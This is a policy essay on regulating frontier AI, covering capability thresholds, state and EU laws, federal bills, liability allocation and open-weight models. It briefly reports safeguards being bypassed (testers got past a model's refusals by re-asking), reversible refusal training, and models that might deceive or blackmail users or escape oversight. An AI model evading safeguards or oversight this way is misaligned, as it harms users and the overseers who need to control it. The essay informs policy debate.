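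Developers have set most of the thresholds themselves. OpenAI rates its models' cyber abilities on its own scale, and the UK institute said its test supported the company's top rating, "Critical", for both models. OpenAI was nevertheless selling GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched on, whereas Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms.

Safeguards and selective release both leave the ability inside the model. Safeguards make it harder for customers to reach, and selective release reduces the number of people who can try. A developer can also try to remove the ability, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but this works poorly when the same skill has legitimate uses. A model that is good at finding software flaws for engineers to repair will also find them for an attacker. A legislature therefore has to decide whether its threshold applies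 to the model with or without safeguards. Applying it with safeguards measures the risk from ordinary customers, while applying it without them measures the risk if someone steals the model or defeats the safeguards, or if the developer publishes the weights.

### State laws that require process

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic abilities, what thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches one. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

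Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, which includes failing to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer has promised in its framework not to release a model that can take over a hardened network unless certain safeguards are in place. Releasing such a model without them would break the law. But SB 53 doesn't set the content of these promises, so the developer could have promised less. It can also lower the standard later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

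New York's RAISE Act changed much as California's legislation did between SB 1047 and SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law of its own, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that developers both publish and carry out.

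There is a good case for process rules. If nobody knows which abilities are dangerous or how to measure them, a fixed ceiling would probably be wrong, and a law that forces developers to reveal their methods helps legislators set a better ceiling later. But waiting becomes riskier as models improve. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), asked for the government to set those standards and for independent auditors to check the models.

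### What the EU can demand

The EU goes further than the states by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, but developers who sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 agree to define levels of risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is the closest thing to a capability ceiling in the law now in force, although developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

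The European Commission can challenge the developer's judgement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Under the Act, it can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can therefore stop a model before or after it reaches the market, but these powers do not require providers to get a licence before release.

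The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is less than half the 7% maximum for a banned use. The difference makes some sense, because an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions has chosen to do something forbidden, while a laboratory may have tested carefully and missed something. But the most expensive sanction for a laboratory is probably losing the EU market, and that loss is not capped at a percentage of turnover.

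### Federal bills that would let the government block a model

In 2025, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Political interest in such testing grew in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to the announcement of Mythos in April and finds it most noticeable among Trump administration officials.

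Several proposals to stop dangerous models followed. A House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A shutdown order comes after a model is running, when it may already have done damage. The government could use a blocking power earlier, but it would have to rely on test results alone.

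By early December, three more detailed proposals were competing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block the dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must do | Can the government stop a model? |
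| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No approval needed before release |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released on 19 November | Undergo evaluation by independent verifiers, without binding federal safety standards | Yes |
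| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction on 3 December | Undergo independent evaluation and obtain approval before release | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government testers and meet government standards | Yes, including by emergency order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September, not passed | Not build superintelligence or listed precursors | The law itself would forbid it |

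The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original version in July 2026, with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It relied on transparency reports and outside verifiers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But it also let an official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to a Foundation for American Innovation article supporting the bill. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November and said that the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version. Without binding safety standards, a developer would know that the government could stop its model but be less able to predict what would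 lead it to do so.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service listed on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore put developers at risk by keeping their models off the market. Under FRONTIER, a release could go ahead unless an official intervened, so the same delay would put the public at risk instead.

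Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. A company may use its best model for months before selling it, so a rule that applied only at release would miss anything that went wrong in the meantime. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

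The three sponsors had published an outline of the bill on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power for serious and immediate dangers. The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Much less time than that passed between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the institute's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra's success.

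All three bills depend on whoever does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan from OpenAI, warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency behind it, which needs the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better, because AI is "hard to measure" and changes too quickly for fixed rules.

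Private verifiers could expand faster than a government office, but if developers choose who examines them, competition might favour lenient verifiers. Government testers avoid that problem only if Congress funds them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft had authorised $100 million a year and special pay for technical experts, whereas the July bill gave most of the work to a new office and did little more than define that office.

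### Forbidding an ability outright

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only pure capability limit, because no test result or safeguard would make a forbidden system lawful. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would also cover systems people already use.

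Any ban of this kind has to choose its precursors carefully, because a narrow list could let a developer legally build something close to superintelligence, while a broad one would cover useful models that are nowhere near it. The ban also creates a stronger form of the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a laboratory that found a listed trait in its model would have found evidence of its own offence. A ban would therefore need outside testers even more than the milder bills do.

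## Which party is better placed to prevent the harm

Economists who study accident law would place the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Sharing Residual Liability* calls this the cheapest cost-avoider principle and traces it to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who published it in 1970. It suits accidents that either side could prevent alone. If two barges are about to collide and either could avoid it by changing course, only one needs to turn, and the duty should fall on the one that can turn more easily.

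Preventing other accidents takes care from both sides. Avoiding a car crash, for example, requires both working brakes and a driver who presses them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law to such cases. Where several parties can each reduce the expected harm, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party a reason to do too little to prevent it.

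The same work says that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability among the many parties behind an AI agent, but Colorado is at least a partial exception. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the state's new law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under state antidiscrimination law.

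Liability rules determine who pays after an accident, whereas bans on uses and limits on capabilities govern what people do beforehand. The reasoning about liability also applies to these bans and limits, because complying with them costs some parties far less than others.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a flaw in a model causes an average of €20,000 of harm a year at each company that deploys it. The developer can remove the flaw for everyone with a safeguard that costs €2 million a year, or each deployer can prevent the harm equally well by checking the model's output, which costs €5,000 a year.

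The checks cost €5,000 per deployer, so they are cheaper than the safeguard only if there are fewer than 400 deployers. A popular general-purpose model has far more than 400 business customers, so on these numbers the duty belongs with the developer.

The developer's advantage is that it pays only once. That advantage shrinks when the harm depends on local facts that the developer cannot see, because a single safeguard then misses some of it. If the safeguard prevents a share s of the harm, the developer's duty costs society €2 million plus the remaining harm, which is (1 − s) × €20,000 × n. The answer now flips at

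n = 2,000,000 ÷ (5,000 − 20,000 × (1 − s)).

| Share of harm the safeguard prevents | Harm left at each deployer | The safeguard is cheaper above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | €0 | 400 deployers |
| 90% | €2,000 | about 667 deployers |
| 80% | €4,000 | 2,000 deployers |
| 75% or less | €5,000 or more | no number of deployers |

A safeguard that blocks lawful uses has a similar effect. If it prevents all the harm but costs each deployer €3,000 a year in lost business, it becomes cheaper than the deployers' checks above 1,000 deployers instead of 400. If each deployer loses €5,000 or more a year, the checks are always cheaper.

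The EU's ban on using AI to read workers' emotions addresses a harm that depends almost entirely on where the system is used. The employer can prevent it by not using the function, while the developer would have to disable a function that other customers may lawfully use on shoppers. The developer is better placed to prevent computer break-ins, because the deployer is the attacker and will not carry out any check.

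A law may also need to bind both parties. Suppose a flaw in an AI system causes €8 million of harm a year across 400 deployers. The developer can find and document the flaw for €2 million, but this prevents only 20% of the harm if the deployers ignore the warning. The deployers' checks also cost €2 million in total and prevent only 20% of the harm if nobody has told the deployers what to look for. Together, the two measures prevent all of it. Binding only one party therefore costs €8.4 million in precautions and remaining harm, compared with €8 million under no rule and €4 million if the law binds both.

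The party that takes a precaution may not end up paying for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that is liable for accidents at its customers' firms, and notes that the provider might easily pass the cost on through higher access fees. A duty on developers may therefore save deployers less money than they expect.

### The case for binding users

Supporters of use rules point out that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on what someone does with it. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing would be to make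 it refuse to write emails.

In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026), a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, applies similar reasoning to testing. He argues that regulators cannot foresee every task, tool and setting in which a model will operate, since some of the tools do not exist when the tests take place.

Developers can often see more context than this argument assumes, which is the best objection to it. In the phishing example, the model only writes text. An AI agent may also build the linked page and send the message, in which case the model handles all the evidence. An attacker can split the work between several accounts, but that takes effort. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account after the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say this is far easier than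 building safety into the model, and they would require every host to monitor and report misuse. They cite the cheapest-preventer principle in support, although a host is usually upstream of the user.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on context. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They want most defences placed where attacks arrive. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious addresses can stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

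Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Results from the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range support this reply, because newer OpenAI models succeeded where an older one had failed, and much of that difference came from the models.

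Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is also narrower than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also want outsiders to keep probing models, so that defenders get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They prefer outsiders because developers have little incentive to look hard. Their argument undermines the idea that a model that passes a test is safe everywhere, but it leaves a good case for testing.

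Another argument is that general-purpose tools should not be regulated. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (quoted in Willison, 2024) says that the creator of a model can't rule out harmful uses, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can't. He argues that if creators were liable for those uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. He would instead regulate the use of AI in high-risk fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The same position appears in the title of a February 2026 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Stoica compares models with people, noting that the law punishes criminal acts but doesn't lock everyone up for being capable of crime.

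Howard's objection is strong against making developers liable for whatever their customers do. It is much weaker against a duty to test a model and report the results, especially when the duty falls only on large firms, as California's main duties do. The comparison with word processors is also less convincing now, because an AI model, unlike a word processor, might take over a company's network by itself.

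Stoica's comparison has a similar weakness. Punishment deters people, and nobody can run thousands of copies of one person. The law also restricts some people because of what they might do, for instance by requiring a licence to practise medicine. Stoica accepts this, and would keep testing and certification as a baseline for AI, alongside continuous checks on how systems behave in use. That puts him closer to the supporters of developer duties than his title suggests.

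### The case for binding developers

Some dangers arise before a model has any users to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, for example, that a tendency to deceive would form during training and that customers could do little about it later. If a model might blackmail or defraud its users, a rule that binds those users makes little sense, because they are the potential victims.

An opponent can reply that a dangerous tendency does damage only if the system can act on it. Buytaert points out in *Responsibility follows control* that a model can generate a database command, but the command runs only if people have given the system the necessary permissions. A deployer can therefore contain a model without understanding its faults, by limiting its access, requiring approval for risky actions and keeping a way to reverse them.

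This is good advice for an office assistant, but it is less reassuring for an agent that needs wide access to be useful. It is also not a reason to leave a laboratory that runs its own unreleased models unregulated, because in that case the developer is also the deployer. The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September 2026 cites incidents in which models had already escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes.

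Users also have trouble detecting faults they inherit from a model. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a firm that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The firm can test the summaries and have people review them, but it cannot easily find weaknesses in the underlying general-purpose model.

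A developer's knowledge of its model's faults might justify no more than a duty to disclose them. Customers told about every known fault could decide whether to use the model for, say, medical notes. But a developer can disclose only the faults it has looked for, so a useful duty to disclose must include a duty to test. Customers must also be able to act on the information, and many have less technical skill than the developer. Disclosure is most useful for faults that customers can work around, and least useful when the people at risk have no dealings with either firm.

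Penalties for users work badly when a single misuse could be catastrophic, because a fine can't undo deaths and offenders can't pay more than they own. In the invented example, checks by the 300 deployers would cost €1.5 million, compared with €2 million for the developer's safeguard. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that one of them ignores the duty and causes €1 billion of damage. This raises the expected cost of relying on deployers by €1 million, to €2.5 million, so the developer's safeguard becomes cheaper, provided it withstands a determined attacker.

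The hardest question for this argument is whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators should look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They argued in 2024 that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the physical work, such as obtaining materials and growing cells safely. Hong and colleagues' later trial with novices is consistent with that, though not conclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor also reported that openly released models added little risk in automated search for software flaws. That finding may have been right about 2024 models, but it is a poor guide to models that can take over a hardened network.

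Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or distributor. Both conditions are reasonable, but it is hard to decide how clear the evidence must be, because the clearest evidence that a model can enable a catastrophe would come only after one had happened.

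### Who takes which side

Critics of unreliable AI tend to prefer rules on use. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, published their essay in *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter about AI that does not work as advertised. If the main problem is that AI systems make bad decisions about patients, borrowers and job applicants, it makes sense to regulate the hospitals, banks and employers that use them.

People who worry about catastrophe tend to want rules on development, because they see the model itself as the danger. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants an international agreement that bans the development of superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He thinks lighter regulation may be easier to pass in the meantime.

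Many people do not fit this division. Buytaert firmly supports open weights but would let a government block a release in rare cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan take catastrophic risks seriously but would rather regulate large AI companies as a whole than individual models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, but they see no legal tool for requiring this.

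The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders is the clearest exception to this division. Its signatories include organisations known for their concern about catastrophe, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as consumer and civic groups such as Public Citizen and Common Cause. They mentioned both binding standards for advanced AI and safety rules for children's use of chatbots. The consumer groups evidently supported regulating both development and use.

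### How a weak duty can make products less safe

The cheapest-preventer principle compares what each party's precautions would cost, but a duty on one firm can also change how much another firm does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a model from game theory, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published. The players are a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular market. They act in this order:

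1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two firms settle how they will share the revenue.
3. The developer invests in safety and performance, or drops out.
4. The specialist builds on the developer's work, or drops out.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Let x be the level of safety that the developer reaches and y the level of the finished product. Revenue equals y, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms share revenue equally, their profits are:

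- developer: y/2 − x²
- specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost the firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below its current 0.5. The developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The specialist stays, since it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

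That drop is small, but a lower minimum can cause a larger one. Under the same equations, the developer stops investing at any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, and the product ends up exactly at the minimum, as much as a quarter below its unregulated safety level. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before. Above 0.5, the product becomes safer than without regulation, unless the requirement is so strict that a firm drops out.

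Legal safety duties on both firms can make both better off, because each can then count on the other to invest. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each firm adds 0.5, safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not rely on a voluntary agreement, because once the developer had invested its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. The developer would expect that and invest less.

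When Laufer and colleagues add performance to the model, they prove that in a broad class of cases, some weak minimum on the specialist will still backfire. The main condition is that both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. Laufer and colleagues also find that a minimum never backfires if it applies only to the developer, but can if it applies to both firms and is too weak.

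Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. The model treats safety as a single quantity to which both firms contribute, so the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. Real precautions are often less interchangeable. A medical software firm can check summaries against patients' records, but it may be unable to repair a weakness in the model. The proofs also cover only one developer and one specialist. A developer with competitors might lose customers if it cut its spending on safety.

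The result holds only if the market already rewards safety, because a weak rule can reduce only the safety that firms would have provided without it. Hospitals will pay for accurate summaries, but customers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from cyberattacks, so the developer may have little voluntary investment in that protection to withdraw. The backfiring effect is therefore a more serious concern for ordinary product quality than for catastrophic misuse.

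The model also has little bearing on a pure use ban. Its specialist is a software firm that improves a product. The EU's ban instead requires an employer to stop using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, and the developer cannot save money by leaving that task to the employer. The model applies best to laws that require downstream firms to assess and reduce risks.

### Are use rules lighter?

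Texas's House Bill 1709 would have regulated uses of AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan use it to challenge the belief that rules on use burden innovation less than rules on models. The bill would have required a risk management plan and an impact assessment for certain decisions, and it defined those decisions so broadly that they included the smaller choices leading up to a final one.

On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. An employer who used a language model to help write the job description might also have needed them. The documents would have included technical questions that AI researchers struggle to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that some companies would have given up on AI and others would have left every decision about it to senior management.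 They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a new technology when many people experiment with it.

Their examples show how broadly the bill could be read, but not what compliance would have cost. They accept that a court might have rejected the broadest reading as absurd, and Texas never enacted the bill, so nobody had to comply. The employer in their social media advertisement example is a small business, but they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI. The bill also imposed duties on developers and distributors, so not all of its burden came from regulating use.

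Even so, the total cost depends heavily on how many parties a duty covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Using the invented figures from the worked example, a duty that costs each developer €2 million a year would cost ten developers €20 million. A duty that costs each deployer €5,000 a year would exceed that total once it covered more than 4,000 deployers, and a bill that covered most of the larger employers, banks and insurers in Texas could easily have reached that number.

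A use rule can also be easy to comply with. The EU's ban on emotion recognition covers every employer in the EU, but an employer that does not want to read workers' emotions has to do almost nothing. The narrower law that Texas passed instead of HB 1709 likewise requires little of companies that do not intend harm. Use rules become burdensome when every user must document lawful activity, as do developer rules that require a licence before each release.

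Moving HB 1709's paperwork to developers would not have achieved the same thing for less money. A developer can test whether its model tends to favour some groups over others, but only the bank using the model knows which applicants it turned down and what part the model played in the decision.

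## What open weights do to each duty

A developer has far less control over a model that people can download than over an identical one that it hosts. This affects both capability limits and use bans, since each works better if somebody can still intervene after release.

### The same model, hosted and downloaded

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its hosted models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The government was concerned about an alleged method of bypassing the models' safeguards (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic blocks most advanced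 AI models after US bars foreign use*). It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

If Anthropic had published the weights before the order arrived, everyone with a copy could have carried on using it.

| What the developer can do after release | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log requests and look for misuse | Yes | No, because requests never reach the developer |
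| Check and close accounts | Yes | No, because users need no account |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes, and it can change the filter at any time | No, because whoever runs the copy can leave the filter out |
| Correct a fault | Yes, for all customers at once | It can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | It can take down its own download page, but not other people's copies |

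The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently. Refusal training stays in the released weights, but it gives little protection because people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. When the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

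A developer can also both publish weights and sell hosted access, as most of the leading Chinese developers do (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). These developers can still close an account on their own service, but the person who loses it can download the model instead.

Customers benefit from the developer's loss of control over an open model. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep patients' records on its own machines, and nobody else can change or discontinue the model it relies on. In June, businesses that had built products on Claude Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. Such an order would not have cut them off from an open model they ran themselves.

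### A capability limit has to work before release

A developer that hosts its model can meet a capability limit in stages, by giving a few firms access, watching what they do, tightening a filter and then admitting more. If someone discovers a latent capability six months later, the developer can still try to block it. A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded, so it has to make the right decision before release.

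A regulator can therefore reasonably test a hosted model with its safeguards in place, but should test an open release without them. A model that passes when hosted could then fail if its weights are released. That would be fair to open developers, because the public faces a different risk in each case.

Even a careful test may underestimate what an open model can do. AISI thinks its own results are slight underestimates because it made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance. People who download a model can make that effort for years, with tools that did not exist when the regulator ran its tests.

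A regulator that wrongly blocks an open release can allow it a month later, but it cannot recall weights once they are released. This is a good reason for caution, unless an equally capable model is already available for download.

Several powers in current and proposed law come too late for open weights. A recall by the European Commission, or an emergency shutdown order under the House bill of July 2026, could stop a hosted model completely. Once weights are published, such orders could at most stop companies within the regulator's reach from distributing them further. The MONITOR Act's licence would come in time, because a developer would need it before release.

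Duties that continue after release create the opposite problem, because an open developer may be unable to comply. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 California law that required the makers of operating systems to ask for each user's age when setting up an account. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of the free operating system Linux may have no user accounts. Legislators revised the law to exempt anyone who distributes software under licences that let people copy, redistribute and modify it.

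Slater concludes that duties should match what each party knows and controls. For an open model, this principle supports a duty to test before release and counts against a duty to monitor users afterwards. Some dangers remain that no one can control, which makes testing before release more important.

A national law also cannot bind a developer abroad that publishes weights there. The United States could forbid American companies to use a Chinese model, but the people most likely to attack a network or build a weapon would ignore the ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this point against such bans. He wants mandatory testing instead, and accepts that it would have to be global and include China to be effective.

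### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate comes from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who compared models on 3 December 2026 using an index that combines many tests (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). For each open model, he looked for the first closed model on public sale to have reached the same score. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

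The figure depends on the measurement date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. It will shrink again when a better open model appears. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag behind the frontier is longer.

Other estimates range from four to eight months. They include figures on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, a fit to task-length data in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and a US government evaluation described in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

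| Source and date | Open model | What the estimate covers | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Leading open models | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
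| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |

These numbers are not strictly comparable. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading picture of the gap over several years.

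The estimates of how far open models lag in cyber capability matter most for a capability limit, and they are longer than Raschka's estimate of the general lag. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models four months older on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models may be further behind on long autonomous attacks, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks to test on. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

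A capability limit on closed models can stay effective for roughly as long as this lag. Suppose a law makes a developer put strict account checks on a model that can break into well-defended networks. If an open model with the same ability appears six months later, the checks will have delayed attackers by six months. AISI regards this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses.

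The lag may be longer for sudden advances. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open developers will soon match the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

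A limit can also change the lag. If a regulator holds back a closed model for three months while open developers keep working, defenders' six-month lead shrinks to three months, unless they get early access, as selected firms did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But some open developers may train on the outputs of closed models (distillation). Holding back a model would delay them too, because they cannot train on its outputs until people outside the laboratory can use it.

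People disagree about how much open developers depend on distillation. Amodei believes it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Masnick thinks the accusations against Kimi K3 were exaggerated, because the model it supposedly copied, Claude Fable 5, had been available for too short a time. If Masnick is right, withholding closed models would do less to slow open ones, and a limit would lose its effect sooner.

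When the ability reaches an open model, it may also be cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long attack attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for older closed models with roughly similar performance.

### A use ban still applies, but with less evidence

The EU's ban on reading workers' emotions applies however the employer obtained its model. An employer that downloads an open model, runs it on its own computer and scores its workers' faces breaks the ban just as it would with a paid subscription. The ban also works well when the weights come from abroad, because the employer, the cameras and the workers are within a European regulator's reach even if a Chinese developer is not.

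However, the ban is harder to enforce when an employer runs an open-weight model itself. If the employer uses a hosted assistant, the host may have records of thousands of pictures of faces, each with a question about mood. A regulator can ask for those records, and the Commission expects suppliers to act when their own checks reveal a banned use. If the employer runs its own copy, the pictures and mood reports stay on its machines, which is also how a hospital can keep its records private. The regulator then has to rely on complaints, witnesses, or whatever records it finds on those machines that the employer has not deleted.

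The regulator also loses the ability to stop many users at once. If 500 employers use the same mood-reading feature on a software firm's hosted service, one order to that firm can end all 500 uses. If each employer has installed an open model and built the feature itself, the regulator has to find them one by one and may need 500 orders.

Few employers are likely to go to that trouble, so open weights may do limited damage to this ban. Most will buy a finished product from a software firm, which the ban also covers. Employers are also easy to find, and their workers can complain. Open weights weaken bans much more for fraud and other harms where the user is anonymous or is a private person outside the Act's definition of a deployer.

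### The EU's exemptions for open-source releases

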